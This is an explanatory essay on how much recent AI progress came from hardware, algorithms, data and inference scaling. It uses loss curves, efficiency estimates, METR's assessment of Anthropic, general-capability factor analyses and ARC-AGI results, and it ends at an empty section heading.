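When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME. In one, accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and in the other with the compute used to think about each question. Both lines were roughly straight, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread them. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so every step to the right multiplied the compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, the next 15 points require ten times as much again.

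For training, the line cannot stay straight for ever. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

performance = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If performance starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 1, a model reaches 40 per cent when C equals M, 56 per cent with ten times as much compute and 59.6 per cent with a hundred times. Many details of the method affected only how quickly performance approached the ceiling, but some changed the ceiling, and extra compute could not make up for a method with a lower one.

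Hardware can also be used for thinking time, which is separate from training and improves a finished model's answers without changing its parameters. The simplest method is to take a vote among many attempts. With 64 attempts, this raised o1's score on the AIME from 74 to 83 per cent. A model can also write a longer chain of thought, but it has to learn how to use the extra length, which is largely what reinforcement learning taught these models. A company pays for thinking time on every question, whereas it pays for training once.

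Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending on answers can grow. Models may be doing bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, or their compute may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second kind of growth will eventually make the models too expensive to use.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) also distinguishes systems by whether they benefit from thinking for longer than they did in training. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of working on any problem in training. In one kind of system, extra thinking helps up to 100,000 tokens but no further. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were like this. In the other kind, a million tokens are better still, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes developers began to master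 it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

He proposes measuring it with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of the training limit at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the limit divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts 10 more points from a hundredfold increase and the model gains 5, the slope is 0.5. He sets the limit at the level that covers 99 per cent of training compute, so that a few unusually long problems don't distort the result.

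With compute extrapolation, a single test score no longer describes what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that if results keep improving even at high spending, a score at one fixed budget is not a satisfactory measure, and it would be better to report how much each increase in spending adds. METR also has some reason to think that new models improve most on earlier ones at high budgets, where they can reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

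Tillman expects the ceiling to be highest in fields such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is getting closer. Pachocki sees the same difficulty of measuring progress in training. He says in the interview that a problem that takes a year may have a clear test of success at the end, but what to do on the first day is still an open question. A model therefore has to learn to judge partial progress, and he thinks it gets some of that ability from pretraining, by learning what good unfinished work looks like.

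## 2026: how much of the progress came from hardware

While reinforcement learning produced most of the visible gains, many people in the field came to think that pretraining had stalled. Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of this view at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, when he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to train on. Two months later, GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. It took about ten times as much pretraining as earlier models, but o3 soon beat it with a weaker base model. Raschka disagreed at the time, saying that pretraining had become boring but had not reached a plateau.

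### OpenAI's loss curve

Outsiders could first check this in November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, meeting in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the earlier line and by 0.156 a year on the later one, about seven times as fast. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released 21 months later, has one of 0.761. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken more than five years. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model has reached 0.732.

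The belief in a stall was roughly right about OpenAI's recent past but wrong about what came next. As Mowshowitz noted, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, which does not show up in the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity either.

OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used, so the curve alone cannot show how much of the recent fall came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, we can only make estimates under different assumptions. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, roughly ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.03. At that rate, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would have taken thousands of times GPT-4.5's compute, which no company could have afforded.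 But GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run. Under the scaling law that OpenAI fitted in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, so about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute would have been enough. An increase of that size in 21 months is possible.

### Is the bend real?

OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would lower this loss without making them better at predicting other text. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

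A more specific worry is the change of tokenizer. GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice as large as GPT-4's, so its tokens are longer on average and therefore harder to predict. If they were 5 per cent longer, a loss of 0.904 per new token would be equivalent to 0.861 per old one. The early part of the curve would then be steeper than it looks, and the bend less sharp. This would not affect the fall in 2026, as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for later models.

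gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the fall, in which research did not suddenly speed up. gw points out that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used computers it previously couldn't exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the best explanation so far.

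If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate. Hardware would also account for a good part of the progress in 2026, because there were computers sitting unused until a method worked.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has not sped up nearly as much as the improvement in OpenAI's loss. In the previous two years, the index sped up more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR put forward on 5 December to explain the mismatch. It holds that models differ in how well they use additional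 output tokens, so the same improvement in prediction could lead to different gains on benchmarks. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. The table shows some of the figures 机器之心 reported. Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the trends can be compared.

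| Date | Claude model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss also stayed flat across three generations of Sonnet. Whether it has fallen faster since then depends on which models we count. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, it fell by about 0.020 a year. Between April and November 2026, the lowest loss among released models fell at almost the same rate, 0.022 a year, reaching 0.237 with Fable 5.2. If we count the unreleased model instead, the rate roughly doubles to 0.043. That comparison is a little unfair to the earlier years, for which Anthropic published no results for unreleased models. However, the unreleased model is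 a real advance, scoring 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That limit is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, but most outsiders had assumed the models used more. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

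According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their figures. That makes it risky to generalise from Anthropic to the whole industry. We also cannot work out from the 10²⁶ FLOPs limit how fast Anthropic's training compute grew, because the company has not published each model's compute. Kaplan knows those numbers and is well placed to judge, but outsiders cannot repeat his calculation.

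### Dividing progress between compute, data and algorithms

Epoch AI seems to disagree with Kaplan. Its overview page, *AI scaling*, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". To compare the two claims, we need a common unit for progress from chips and progress from ideas. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it.

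Suppose last year's method takes 10²⁴ operations to reach a loss of 2.0 and this year's takes 2.5 × 10²³, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If the company also trains with three times as much compute as last year, its "effective compute" has grown 12-fold, as if it had kept the old method and used 12 times as much compute. Further experiments might show that the fourfold gain consists of a factor of 2.5 from better data and 1.6 from better model design. Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms to find each one's share.

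| Source | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3 | 0.48 | 44% |
| Better data | 2.5 | 0.40 | 37% |
| Better model design | 1.6 | 0.20 | 19% |
| Together | 12 | 1.08 | 100% |

Anson Ho and colleagues made this kind of estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their result: better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute used in training grew about 10 million-fold. Compute therefore accounted for 62 per cent of the progress. Moore's law would give only about a 32-fold improvement over ten years, or 13 per cent of the total progress. The rest of the growth in compute came from specialised chip designs, more chips, longer training and much bigger budgets.

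More recent estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several. In the original study by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a factor of three in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, has a main estimate of six. The estimate in another study was 16. Epoch's own best guess, which includes post-training, is ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

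The range is so wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and some have better methods than others. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 240 million-fold gain in a year. A comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that the post's high estimate depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

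Kaplan and Epoch may both be right, because they describe different periods. Compute contributed more than half of the progress between 2012 and 2023. If methods now improve tenfold a year while training compute grows about fourfold, methods contribute more than 60 per cent of the progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. Epoch AI points out that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate methods should have improved about a million-fold. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences between them look fairly modest.

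Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where the improvement came from. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most features, the increase was less than a factor of 2, and no gain they measured, separate or combined, came close to 22,000. The gains from different features also overlapped, so going from a recurrent network to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

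They then compared transformers at different scales with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was the standard design for text before transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with network size, from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Removing the features that researchers had added to transformers since 2017 barely changed how steeply the loss fell with compute.

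A simplified example shows how a steeper curve has this effect. Suppose an old method needs 10,000 times more compute to halve the part of the loss that training can remove, and a new method needs only 1,000 times more.

| Removable loss | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10¹⁵ operations | 10¹⁵ operations | 1 |
| Half | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| A quarter | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 100 |

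The measured gain from the new method grows tenfold between the second row and the last because compute increases, with no further invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and switching from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to DeepMind's 2022 advice contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements combined would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law gives over ten years.

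Their largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that its training used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the level they extrapolated to. They also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers. But the pattern agrees with other evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and adds that some innovations that depend on scale do not help, or even hurt, performance when compute is low.

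If this is right, some of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Many current models are mixtures of experts, transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. If compute keeps growing, their efficiency relative to an LSTM will keep rising by about 63 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so they show no progress against that baseline.

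### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 method with 2025 text or the reverse. The runs used up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because the training texts differed, the models' losses could not be compared fairly, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions.

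At the largest scale, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two hardly interacted, so a new method didn't need new data to be useful. Together they amount to a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Epoch's figure of tenfold a year. We would expect this gap if many gains appear only at larger scale or come from post-training.

This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most of the progress to design. Their comparison begins with LSTMs, so it includes the switch to transformers, which was the biggest change of design. Patel and Han's comparison leaves that change out because it begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

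The 2019 training text was much like GPT-2's and contained about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model's performance. This filtering may help especially with benchmark questions. Patel and Han also suspect that it matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and would have to train on a heavily filtered collection many times over.

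They also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Training across thousands of chips can fail in many ways, such as when the slopes that backpropagation computes grow too large or the chips run out of memory. Much design work has made more hardware usable by preventing such failures. A comparison of small models does not measure this benefit, because those models would have trained successfully anyway.

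Better data can also come from using more compute. Companies increasingly train models on text that other models have written or filtered. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned to imitate the language model BERT and kept 97 per cent of its abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent does not include the compute used to train BERT itself. Studies that leave out such compute will credit methods or data with some gains that came from hardware.

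### Old methods with modern resources

A more direct test of hardware's contribution is to train an old method, such as the LSTM, with modern amounts of compute and data. LSTMs tested this way improved steadily as they grew, but more slowly than transformers. If that trend holds at larger scales, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match the transformers of 2023. It would probably still have become a useful language model, but much later and at much greater cost.

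Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann tried something similar with images in 2023. They used plain multilayer networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, with a few modern additions to make training stable. This design has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. After training on millions of labelled photographs and some fine-tuning, the network scored about 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the best result in 2011 had been about 80. Scale made up for much of the missing inductive bias. But on ImageNet with corrected labels the network reached only 58 per cent, while the best modern networks get around 90. AlexNet had scored about 59 per cent on the original labels in 2012, with far less data.

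Counting phrases is an even older way to predict text. The program looks up the last few words in a large collection of text to see what usually came next. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted phrases of up to five words in about 2 trillion tokens, several times more text than GPT-3 later trained on. They used the counts in machine translation, and the translations kept improving as they added text. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens so that they could look up matches of any length. In one test, the longest match gave the correct next token 47 per cent of the time.

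No feasible amount of hardware would turn counting phrases into a general system. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, 60 billion times the number of tokens in the collection. Most of those phrases are nonsense, but most long sentences that people write are also new. If the collection never mentions an okapi sneezing, counting doesn't help predict what the okapi does next, whereas a neural network can use what it has learned about other animals.

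These experiments suggest that hardware is sufficient only for some methods. The method must be able to generalise, and its loss must fall quickly enough for the required compute to be affordable. LSTMs clearly can generalise, but their loss may fall too slowly. Phrase counting can't generalise, so its designers would have needed a new idea no matter how many computers they had.

### Does hardware help people find the methods?

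Hardware may still have contributed to the new ideas. If an innovation helps only at large scale, researchers with small computers may test it, see no benefit and abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would therefore make such innovations harder to discover as well as less useful. Many other ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. Either way, researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas work. Whitfill and colleagues account for this in their forecasts by assuming that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress.

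Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect of growing compute on recent measurements is probably small. He wants to know whether AI systems could improve their own methods very quickly without more hardware, so he must remove the gains that depended on growing compute. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3.

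To correct this, the company would run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, without any growth in compute. Most of the gain remains because compute only tripled between the two measurements. Much less would remain over a decade in which compute grew a million-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case the figures they quote are not greatly inflated. He asks them to publish the data that would show whether this is true.

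His argument concerns the compute used to train the finished model. Research would still depend on experiments, and Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, raises the question of what automated researchers could discover with small experiment budgets.

### Anthropic's acceleration

The most detailed evidence on recent progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval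 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. This is evidence against the view that hardware alone sets the pace, though readers cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

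Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers another possible explanation, an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data, so its judgement should carry more weight than an inference from prices. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's capability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speed-up looks similar but began in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. AI coding assistants were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either.

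Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but gives more of the credit to hardware. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more. He uses a model in which

rate of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The exponents are uncertain, but he says his conclusion does not depend on this particular formula.

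METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can keep each training run fairly small while running many more experiments. Kaplan's article is also consistent with it. He thinks algorithms have been the main source of progress, but he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

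## December 2026: how general the systems are

A single capability score, such as Anthropic's or Epoch AI's, is a fair summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people and proposed a single general ability, which he called g, to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in the test scores of language models, with each model in place of a person.

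### A common factor

Suppose four models take three tests, with these invented scores.

| Model | Sums | Quiz | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Here the correlations are 0.98 for sums and coding, 0.71 for sums and the quiz, and 0.54 for the quiz and coding, or 0.74 on average. A common factor is the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If K tests all have about the same correlation r with each other,

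factor's share of the differences = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

which gives 83 per cent for this table. The other 17 per cent includes facts such as B beating C in the quiz despite being worse overall. Three specialists that each scored 100 on their own test and 0 on the other two would give correlations of −0.5.

Real language models look much more like the table than like the specialists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounts for 90 per cent of the differences between 19 models on five tests of exam knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. In people the usual figure is 40 to 60 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found about 66 per cent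 for 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives about half, for a larger and more varied set of recent tests. The number of tests explains some of the spread. Even if the tests were unrelated, the largest factor would account for at least a fifth of the differences on five tests, but it could account for much less on 39.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

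expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published results. Two models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as other models' results link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

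The slope describes how sharply a test separates models. Epoch's example uses two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index works well as a summary because scores move together. But it assumes that a single ability exists, so a rising index isn't evidence for one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

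### Why the scores rise together

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which by itself makes scores correlate. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. After this correction, the average correlation was 0.71 and the factor's share was 77 per cent, so time explains only part of the pattern.

Model size is a more serious rival explanation for the dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because people don't differ in size a thousandfold, as models do. When Kearns added model size to the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities better predicted results on tests left out of the fitting.

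Shared training data could have the same effect, since most developers train on overlapping collections of web text. They also all know which tests customers look at. The tests may also overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* suggests, based on its own 75 per cent figure, that many popular tests measure the same thing under different names.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both. Epoch found a small hint of the contingent world in a second, barely significant factor that distinguished Anthropic's models. These models were unusually good at operating computers and unusually bad at vision and advanced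 mathematics, which fits the company's priorities at the time.

Krakauer also looked for separate abilities by removing the common factor and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as specialisation beneath the general factor. That average means little, because removing the common part of five scores makes the remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). He also reports that the common factor's share fell from 92 to 64 per cent once reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the later group contains only four models.

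### Does training in one field improve others?

An experiment can separate the two worlds better than correlations can. Researchers train a model in one field and test it in others.

In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere compared models pretrained only on text with models also pretrained on computer code. Those also trained on code did up to 8.2 per cent better, in relative terms, at reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 per cent better on questions about the world. These gains are small next to the twelvefold improvement in programming, but code contains few facts about the world, so some of what the models learned from it carried over to other tasks.

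Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked the same question about post-training. They measured transfer as the relative gain outside mathematics divided by the relative gain in mathematics. If training raises a maths score from 50 to 60 (20 per cent) and other scores from 40 to 42 (5 per cent), the transfer is a quarter. They compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere.

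Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of written solutions. The first also improved in other fields, while the second often lost general abilities. Imitation had shifted the model's choice of words everywhere, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning had changed a few relevant words and little else.

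Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in six fields and found that transfer depended on the field. The model got better at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other subjects, but it improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when it practised them directly. Mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining text and the other three are rare, so training on other subjects probably brought out knowledge the model already had.

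Current models therefore seem to lie between Epoch's two worlds. Skills carry over, most easily into subjects that pretraining covered well, but developers still have to train models for other subjects. All three studies used small models by today's standards, and transfer could be stronger in larger ones.

### Ten abilities, equally weighted

Researchers can test generality by listing the abilities people have and checking each one, instead of asking whether one ability lies behind the scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They list ten abilities, each worth ten points. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results.

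| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory are the most important entries. A model's parameters don't change during use, so by default it doesn't remember earlier conversations. A keeper who tells a new colleague on Monday that the otters dislike herring expects the colleague to know it on Friday, but a model would by default need to be told again.

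*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding up the points, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90. With the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), the same system would score zero, as would GPT-5. That seems too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and converse, but adding up the points is too lenient for a definition meant to capture versatility.

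*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that the ten abilities measure how many fields a system covers but not whether its skills work under new conditions. A developer could in principle raise the score in every row by training for that ability.

### ARC-AGI and learning something new

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to get around this problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the definition behind them, that general intelligence is the ability to acquire any skill humans can, as efficiently as they do. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games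 without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers showed that every game can be solved.

When it launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened next.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
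| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the rise came from changing how models take the test. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best under the standard setup and 99.9 per cent under the other. OpenAI had already found that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With them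 on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. So the low early scores reflected memory as well as reasoning. Even so, 62.7 per cent under the standard setup is a large improvement in six months.

Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they took to complete each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models.

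The yearly ARC Prize contest limits the hardware and allows no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 73. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry that played the games on one graphics card in nine hours. The system writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files and reads them later, and its parameters don't change while it plays. Frieder credits many small design choices rather than any single idea. The modest hardware is a little misleading because the entry started from an open model with 176 billion parameters, which someone else had paid to train.

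Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025*, their report on the previous contest, that AI reasoning was still limited by what a model's knowledge covers. The new results weaken that conclusion for small, self-contained worlds. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Learning the rules of a game within one session is also easier than building expertise in a job over a year.

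### Proofs and long tasks

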